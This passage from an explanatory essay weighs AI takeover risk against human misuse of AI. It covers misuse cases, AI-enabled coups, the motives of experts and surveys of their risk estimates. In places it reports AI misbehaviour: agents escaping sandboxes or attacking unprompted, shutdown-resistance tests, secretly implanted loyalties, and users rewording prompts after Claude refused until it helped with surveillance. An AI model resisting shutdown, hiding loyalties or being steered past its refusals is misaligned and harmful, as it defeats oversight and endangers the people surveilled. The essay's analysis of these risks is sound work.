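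Christiano has suggested that training might succeed where these designs have not. If developers reward a model for deferring to people and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, it may become reliably willing to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* concedes that its argument holds only if this training fails to carry over to new situations. Developers can test many such situations in advance, but they can't safely test one in which the model really could overpower them.

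## The argument that people are the real danger

A machine that always let its owner correct it would also do whatever a bad owner wanted. Many critics think this is the real danger and that fear of an AI takeover is misdirected. They usually make two arguments together. The argument from human frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, is that AI does harm only through human fault or malice. The distraction argument is that talk of a takeover draws attention away from harm AI is already doing.

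In 2023, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a well-known paper criticising language models described the harms of AI as "real and present" and blamed them on "the acts of people and corporations". Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* was published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. ThePrint's *AI isn't what we should be worried about* similarly suggests that dread of AI distracts people from "humanity's own dark nature".

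But the arguments need different evidence. We have to study AI systems and the people who use them to find out whether human fault is the whole problem, and public opinion, parliaments and budgets to find out whether talk of a takeover is a distraction. Such talk could take up too much of everybody's time even if a takeover is a real danger.

### Human fault as the cause

By human frailty, Swoboda and colleagues mean ordinary limitations such as ignorance, bias, carelessness and selfishness, in groups as well as individuals. An engineer may fail to foresee what a system will do, a user may trust it too much, and a regulator may give in to lobbying. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

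1. AI could threaten humanity's existence only with the help of human frailty.
2. So people can reduce the danger by reducing the frailties that contribute to it.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

The technology journalist Carl Franzen, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if he is wrong, people could fight back with other AI systems on their side. He considers it much more likely that people will send AI on destructive missions against one another.

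Franzen's first reason conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. His second is better, but it works only if people's AI is reliably on their side. The same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with people who have AI.

### Misuse on record in 2026

The best support for worrying about people is the harm they already do with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three Malian mobile networks. It can recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and produce a dossier on the owner of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some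 of these records, but the subscriber had the check for one removed from the part of the software that writes the dossiers.

Anthropic banned the account, which stopped Claude from helping with further development. The finished system kept working because it runs on AI models installed on the customer's own computers.

A Chinese intelligence unit that watches religious groups once had many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, it is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Another Chinese operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write to possible informants in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their replies as they arrived. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software had detected its spyware and rewrite the spyware until nothing detected it.

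Claude refused some requests but sometimes still helped the same users. It would not produce a weekly report for a user who wanted to help the Chinese authorities suppress unrest, but the user tried a different prompt and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control". Claude also refused when Iranian security units openly asked it to profile people, but it often helped them write the software they used to do so.

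Jacob Klein, Anthropic's threat intelligence chief, thinks AI is making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). This supports the view that the motives for surveillance are human and older than AI. But the lower cost can matter a great deal, because a government that could once afford to watch a thousand dissidents may now be able to watch everyone those dissidents know.

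Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and could include only misuse of its own models that it had noticed. Other sources suggest that the problem is growing. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported cyberattacks from 2025 in which attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 from 2026, up to 17 November. In 79 of the 2026 cases, AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself, compared with 13 in 2025. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from closer attention.

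Governments and companies have also described more serious attacks. Switzerland confirmed the country's first five cyberattacks that used AI agents, and four succeeded, including two on operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). In November Google attributed the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Such tools work fast but leave obvious traces, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

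No AI takeover has happened, so there is no evidence of one comparable to the record of misuse. But a takeover could happen only once, so we would have no past cases whether the risk was large or small. The record of misuse is also somewhat relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, because criminals and spies are giving AI agents more of the work and are unlikely to supervise them carefully.

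### Coups without soldiers

Misuse could end in permanent rule by a few people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest case for this in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the fact that a dictator depends on officials and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

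Suppose a coup needs the support of 20 commanders, and each is 80% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. If obedient machines replaced 17 of them, the plotter would need only three people, and the chance would rise to 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. But a plotter still gains a lot from needing fewer people, even if those who remain are no more willing.

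Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a system to serve them, and that system could pass on its hidden loyalty when it helped build later ones. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

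No one has taken over a country in this way, so the argument rests on what such systems would make possible. The surveillance system in Mali is a small example of the same mechanism. A consultant worked on it with Claude rather than with a team of engineers, one of whom might have objected to removing the court order or told a journalist about it. The intelligence service still needs officers to arrest people, though, and those officers can refuse.

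A coup of this kind could also turn into an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that anyone who attempted one would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the means to seize the country, and couldn't turn to the people being overthrown for help in controlling it.

### Whether a greater danger makes a smaller one unreal

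Even if people with obedient AI are the greater danger, it doesn't follow that nobody needs to prepare for an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues think the argument from human frailty fails here, largely because "frailty" can mean too much or too little.

If "human frailty" means only malice and obvious carelessness, people might create a dangerous AI without it. For example, several research groups could each work responsibly and publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender of the argument could reply that somebody should have foreseen the danger. But if failing to foresee it counts as frailty, then almost any harm from technology comes from frailty, and telling people to reduce it is as unhelpful as telling drivers not to make mistakes.

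Giving more useful advice requires working out which mistakes matter. OpenAI's engineers would have had to ask, among other things, how an agent might get out of the sandbox. So people who take human fault seriously may have to study the same scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough. They point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so strongly about the risk that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. If leading experts can be that wrong, it seems unwise to rely on people to notice every important mistake in time.

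The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, argues in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024) that the threat others expect from AGI could arrive before AGI does. He asks readers to imagine that AGI will arrive in 2040 and that AI will not act on its own before then. In 2039, AI would already be extremely capable, and some company or government, which he calls Corporation X, would control it. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy and enslave people, it could.

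This argument is a good reason to worry about Corporation X in 2039, but we should still worry about 2040, because AGI would arrive that year even if the company behaved well or the law restrained it. Acemoglu thought it highly unlikely that AI was on the path to AGI. His assumption that people will remain fully in charge until a particular date also looks weaker since July 2026, when agents far from superintelligent attacked a company without anyone telling them to.

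In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, the blogger Scott Alexander had objected to an earlier article by Acemoglu. He compared its argument to saying that because climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry that it could cause famines later.

Someone could accept this and still want to spend all the money on the greater danger. Whether that makes sense depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose a government expects misuse of AI to kill 1,000 people a year on average, and a takeover to kill 100. For each danger, the first $10 million prevents a fifth of the deaths, and each further $10 million prevents half as many as the one before.

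| Money spent on a danger | Deaths prevented if it goes to misuse | Deaths prevented if it goes to takeover |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 200 | 20 |
| Second $10 million | 100 | 10 |
| Third $10 million | 50 | 5 |
| Fourth $10 million | 25 | 2.5 |
| Fifth $10 million | 12.5 | 1.25 |

If the government spends $50 million on preventing misuse, it prevents 387.5 deaths a year. If it moves the last $10 million to preventing a takeover, it prevents 395, because the cheapest ways to prevent misuse are already in use and the cheapest ways to prevent a takeover are not. This is true even though misuse would still kill 625 people a year, over six times as many as a takeover would be expected to kill if the government did nothing to prevent one. Moving another $10 million would be a mistake, because it would prevent 10 deaths a year instead of 25.

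The numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. Ng's estimate of a one-in-10-million chance of extinction over a century works out at about 800 expected deaths, or eight a year. If the risk were that small, the first $10 million would prevent fewer than two deaths a year, and the government should spend everything on misuse. It should do the same if nobody had any useful idea of how to prevent a takeover. However, the example counts only deaths, and people could survive a takeover but permanently lose control of their future. So how to divide the money depends on how large each risk is, what people can do about it and what they are already doing, not just on which risk is larger.

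### Whether talk of a takeover is a distraction

Gebru is one of the best-known defenders of the distraction argument. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she complains that the heads of AI companies present unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) thinks that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly called for serious discussion of actual risks instead of "fearmongering narratives" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

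This argument depends on whether the executives' warnings draw attention away from present harms. The warnings could do this just as easily whether or not the executives mean what they say.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's current harms. California Governor Gavin Newsom, for example, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. According to figures from 2023, Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased.

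This evidence is fairly weak. It predates September 2026, when warnings of extinction became much more prominent. The veto also doesn't rule out that the bill distracted people, because California's legislators had to spend time on it before Newsom could reject it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report a better test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences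 in writing style would not affect the results.

Depending on the experiment, the participants then judged how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter. Headlines about catastrophe raised their rating of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, the same headlines should have made people less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

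The second experiment gave a less reassuring result. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. Throughout, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

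The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people forget about bias and job losses, but they tell us less about the effect of months of such news. Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people supported AI regulation and would sign a petition, but they did not measure how lawmakers spend their time, which research gets funding or which experts governments consult. The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as open questions.

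The difference matters because time and money are limited in a way that worry is not. A person can worry about deepfakes and extinction on the same afternoon, but a parliamentary committee that spends the afternoon on extinction has to discuss deepfakes another day. Likewise, a newspaper may print a story about a future superintelligence instead of one about a faulty program that denies people benefits. An experiment in which researchers choose the headlines cannot measure how often editors make that choice.

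Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They found messages about jobs, relationships and mental health more promising. If they are right, talk of extinction is a fairly weak distraction for the public, although it may waste campaigners' time. But they were writing ten months before Coxon's resignation, and it is too early to know how long its effect will last.

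Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) bases the argument on limited resources. It accepts that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that developing superintelligence before somebody does would be extremely risky. But it advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because in July 2025 it found no evidence that AI agents could soon do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Little more than a year later, Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. Present harms may still deserve most of the money, but it is now much harder to argue that there is plenty of time to deal with future ones.

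Work on one set of harms can also help with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does to society today could make later catastrophes worse. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* also holds that one concern about AI tends to reinforce another. For example, Gebru wants to hold companies liable under existing laws. A company that had to pay for whatever its agents broke would have a reason to build better sandboxes, even if its managers thought a takeover was impossible. Not every measure helps with both sets of harms. Removing biased material from training data could help people who face discrimination now but might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

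### Whom an AI should obey

Some remedies conflict more directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worried that a better-aligned AI would also be more useful to criminals. The problem is clearer if we ask whose orders the AI should follow.

Suppose a company sells a system that does whatever any user asks. The system may be easy to control, but it will also help criminals such as extortionists. The company therefore trains it to refuse harmful requests and to put the company's rules above the user's wishes. This stops some criminals, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the rules. If a president seizes the company, or its chief executive decides to take over the government, the system will follow that person's rules just as reliably.

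Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Such a system could refuse, as the soldiers in Moscow did in 1991. But it could also misjudge whether an order is part of a coup. For example, a government might lawfully dismiss a general for plotting against it. An AI system that helps to run the army, having heard only the general's side, might conclude that the government is staging a coup and refuse its orders. If nobody could overrule the system, people would have lost control of part of the army to a machine that was trying to protect them.

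Developers could try to build a system that may refuse to do something but never resists when people switch it off or retrain it. If the system misjudged the government and refused an order, the government could replace it, though it might lose valuable time in an emergency. But a tyrant who controlled the system could retrain it until it stopped refusing. So somebody has to decide who may change the system, and that is a political problem as much as a technical one. For example, a country might require a court and a parliamentary committee to approve any change to its army's AI, but this would protect people only as long as the army respected the court. An intelligence service that runs models on its own computers, as Mali's customer for the surveillance system does, can also ignore any rules that an AI company sets for its products.

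Acemoglu concludes that people would not be safe even if researchers solved alignment. Corporation X could use a perfectly aligned AI for its own purposes, and safeguards against malicious users would not apply to the company itself. He points out that no amount of car safety research would have stopped the driver who used a car as a weapon at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. A second company with equally powerful AI might not help, because competition could make both more ruthless. Corporation X might also damage democracy unintentionally, for instance by making its shareholders extremely rich.

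Acemoglu therefore aims his remedies at companies and governments. In *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, he calls for antitrust action against the dominant platforms, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, public investment in AI that complements human work, and rights for people over the data AI systems use.

Antitrust action could make loss of control more likely if it left several smaller companies racing one another, each with a reason to cut short its safety tests. Amodei's proposal that leading companies agree on how fast to proceed could also conflict with antitrust law, under which agreements between competitors to hold back are generally suspect. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons involve less of a conflict, because they would deny a would-be dictator some of the most useful tools for seizing a country and also leave fewer such tools within reach of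 a misaligned AI.

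## What experts' opinions and motives show

Amodei's proposal that companies agree on a pace of AI development would benefit those already ahead, which is one reason some people distrust his warnings. Most people cannot check for themselves whether AI might escape human control, so they have to rely on people who know more. Those people may have something to gain or know less than they seem to.

### What companies could gain from a warning

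The critics suspect different motives. Ng thinks the companies want publicity and rules that would hold back new competitors. LeCun told a US senator in November 2025 that people were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open-source models, which compete with the paid products of OpenAI and Anthropic. Jordan thinks companies that plan to sell shares to the public want an excuse for missing targets. He told Cerf that once they have to face shareholders every three months, they can say they were saving humanity.

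In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames the industry for how everybody now talks about AI. He argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. If so, the people who issue the warnings are not lying. People can sincerely believe something they have a financial reason to believe, so the fact that a company profits from fear does not show that its staff are pretending.

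There is little evidence that a planned campaign was behind the warnings of September 2026. Ng thinks there was one, but Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting found imitation rather than coordination. Within days of Coxon's resignation, tech workers were copying the format of his posts as a joke.

The suspicion about regulation has more support. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts, and one of their main concerns was regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments that should oversee them. But a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. Fire is a real danger, for example, and firms that make fire doors profit from strict fire regulations.

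If fear of AI were good for business, most technology companies would probably spread it. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in 2024 for The Obsolete Newsletter and found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had described fear of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called it overhyped, and Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, OpenAI and Meta had opposed the Californian safety bill that Newsom vetoed.

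Lovely also found that Altman had become more optimistic as OpenAI grew. Despite his 2015 warning, Altman said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. One reader replied that a cynic would do exactly this, talking up the danger while OpenAI needed support and dropping the subject when it got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015.

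So fear does not help technology companies in general, though it could still help a company like Anthropic, which presents itself as more careful than its rivals. And Lovely was writing nearly two years before Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown.

### People with little to sell

Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote. Nor did Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when they began to warn about AI. According to "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders", a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the idea seemed foolish, and later advised Amodei against making AI systems ever larger. They do have a book to sell and an institute devoted to this danger, but they want the AI companies to stop, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing for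 those companies.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Even Jordan, who has little patience with Hinton's argument, told Cerf that Bengio was "a little different" because he works directly on safety.

Jordan is harsher about young employees who resign. He thinks they know they will attract attention, and says they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. That may be true of some, but a former employee who still owned shares would probably lose money if a warning led to strict regulation. Coxon also wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduced, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, while he hears the same people express fear. Lovely heard something similar from an employee of one AI company, who had discussed the subject privately with many of those involved and thought their concern was usually genuine.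 Outsiders can't check either account, but if Coxon is right, the companies' public statements understate how worried their staff are.

Some people outside the industry have also changed their plans. In 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the field, and immediately announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone. Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so he may not have felt he was giving up much.

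### Anthropic's delay

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

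The training delay probably has little effect on safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which does not bind any other company.

The delay is also weak evidence that the warnings are more than talk, because losing six weeks hurts a company in a race. But the announcement also made Anthropic look responsible, and nearly two months earlier Jordan had predicted that companies would use safety to excuse missed targets. A delay that lost Anthropic many of its customers would be much harder to explain as publicity.

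### What the doubters have to lose

People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. LeCun used to work for Meta, which gave away its models, and restrictions on them would have hurt the company. His start-up is now betting on a new kind of AI, which would look less necessary if today's language models were about to become superintelligent. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

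Lovely, citing a book by the journalist Cade Metz, writes that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. LeCun and other Facebook researchers were there to support Zuckerberg, who did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

Even people with no financial stake in AI can have a private motive for doubt, because it is more comfortable to think that the danger is small. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, admits that part of him had resisted thinking about it. He wondered how he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everybody within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it.

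These motives don't settle who is right. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the danger is equally real whether or not talking about it is profitable. Motives matter most when listeners have only someone's word for a claim, and less when others can check it, as researchers at Google DeepMind did by running their own version of Palisade's shutdown test.

### Whether either side is ignorant

Honest experts can still be wrong because they have never heard the other side's best argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for this problem among people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

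The participants' opinions formed two clusters. One group tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They thought future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group tended to see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Still, 77% of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

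Many participants did not know the central idea in the case for an AI takeover. Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all, which overstates their unfamiliarity with it.

People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the link between knowledge and worry was fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that others overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion.

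It is also unclear whether knowing the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read them. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% of participants expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, far more than knew the term for the reasoning behind this. The charge of ignorance doesn't fit LeCun, because he rejected the argument after Russell explained it to him.

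The safety researchers also knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine learning methods. This gives some support to Jordan's complaint that many of the young people who warn about AI have never done real engineering. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and most came through the fellowship programme that also funded it. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to reply.

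Gowers thinks his own doubts came from ignorance. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which his main argument was roughly that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now regards this as an objection that occurs to everybody at first and has well-known replies. After reading more, he takes the danger more seriously but remains very uncertain.

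### Weeks of argument

Gowers may be unusual. Field asked participants to read a short text, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then rate the same statements again. Their opinions hardly changed.

For a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptionally good record of predicting events. After weeks of reading and debate, neither group had moved much towards the other. The worried group put the chance that AI would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

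The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even that would probably narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The groups' views were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Such harm could be extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. So the sceptics mostly thought that severe harm was unlikely this century, but they did not think the idea was absurd.

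The two sides still disagreed after weeks of hearing each other's arguments, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain the gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version of the project, presents it as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration. A likely explanation for the gap is that people differ in how much they trust a plausible argument about something that has never happened. Superforecasters succeed partly by expecting the world to go on much as before, which is usually a good rule but would fail badly if AI were unlike earlier technologies.

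If the disagreement is largely about timing, it matters how well people predict AI progress. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that dangerous AI is far off, though a system can improve at programming without becoming more likely to seek power.

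### What surveys of researchers found

Field's sample was small, but others have asked thousands of researchers. In the best-known of these surveys, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals. Among other things, they asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

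Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the results for the 1,321 people who answered one version of that question. The median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%. Researchers disagreed very widely, though headlines about the 5% suggested a consensus.

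Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warns that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

A University College London (UCL) survey in the summer of 2024 found less concern about AI. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the 4,260 researchers surveyed thought that AI had more benefits than risks, and only 9% thought the reverse. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that the threat to humanity's existence was not their main concern.

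The two surveys are compatible. People can want protection against an unlikely disaster without thinking about it often, so someone who believes there is a 5% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about disinformation, which already exists.

Both surveys are now old, given how quickly AI has changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Unease has evidently spread well beyond a few campaigners. But the researchers may want a slowdown because they fear misuse or unemployment, so the survey does not show how many expect a takeover.

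Kauk also put Grace's question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. The models' answers named loss of control as the most likely cause 88% of the time and hardly ever named misuse. Kauk thinks the models agree because they are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including earlier surveys. Human researchers also read one another's estimates, so ten colleagues who all say 10% may provide little more evidence than one.

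### What a probability of catastrophe means

AI researchers often call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe their "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people first heard of these estimates in September 2026. The figure most of them saw came from Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

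The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which Nanda called "ridiculously high". According to Ball, Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70%.

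Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. This is largely right. We can test a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by checking whether it rains on about one in ten such days, but we can't test Hubinger's estimate that way. If people are still alive in 2036, that won't prove him wrong, because he may have thought survival almost 90% likely.

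A figure like Hubinger's expresses a degree of belief and is not based on data. The same is true of doubters' figures, such as Ng's one in 10 million. Somebody who puts extinction at 10% thinks it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Such numbers are still useful, because "a serious risk" could mean one in ten to one person and one in a million to another, and those would justify very different policies.

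Estimates also need the same event, date and conditions before anybody can compare them.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the 2023 survey (median) | 5% | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date |
| Worried group in the forecasting project | 20% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 |
| Sceptical group in the forecasting project | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 |
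| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | No date |
| Williams | 70% | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years |
| Ng | 1 in 10 million | Extinction | Within a century |

Even a careful reader can mix up these estimates. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's correctly but treats it as a forecast for 2030, which was Coxon's date. Few of the estimates measure the chance of an AI takeover. Hubinger's, for instance, covers extinction by any route, including misuse.

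### Carlsmith's six premises

A single probability estimate is hard to dispute when the reasoning behind it isn't shown. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith tried to do better by breaking the danger into six steps and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that all six steps happen by 2070.

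| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI agents that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
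| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This estimate comes much closer than most to measuring the chance of a takeover, because it leaves out people who use AI to seize power and catastrophes in which AI does not seek power. Carlsmith did not think the result was precise. When he used the lowest and highest figures that seemed reasonable to him, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also regrouped the argument into three premises to test whether the way he had divided it was influencing him, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was so used to thinking in six steps. In May 2022, a year after he first released the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

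The main objection is that multiplying the probabilities of each stage can mislead. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that the uncertainties may be linked. For example, if developers turned out to be bad at aligning AI, they might also be bad at noticing and stopping what it did. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. In practice, it is hard to imagine that three things have already gone wrong and then properly judge how likely the fourth is.

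If Carlsmith was too optimistic about the third, fourth and fifth steps, and the right figures were 60%, 80% and 60%, the result would be 14%. If he was too pessimistic and they were 20%, 50% and 20%, it would be 1%. None of these figures is absurd, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

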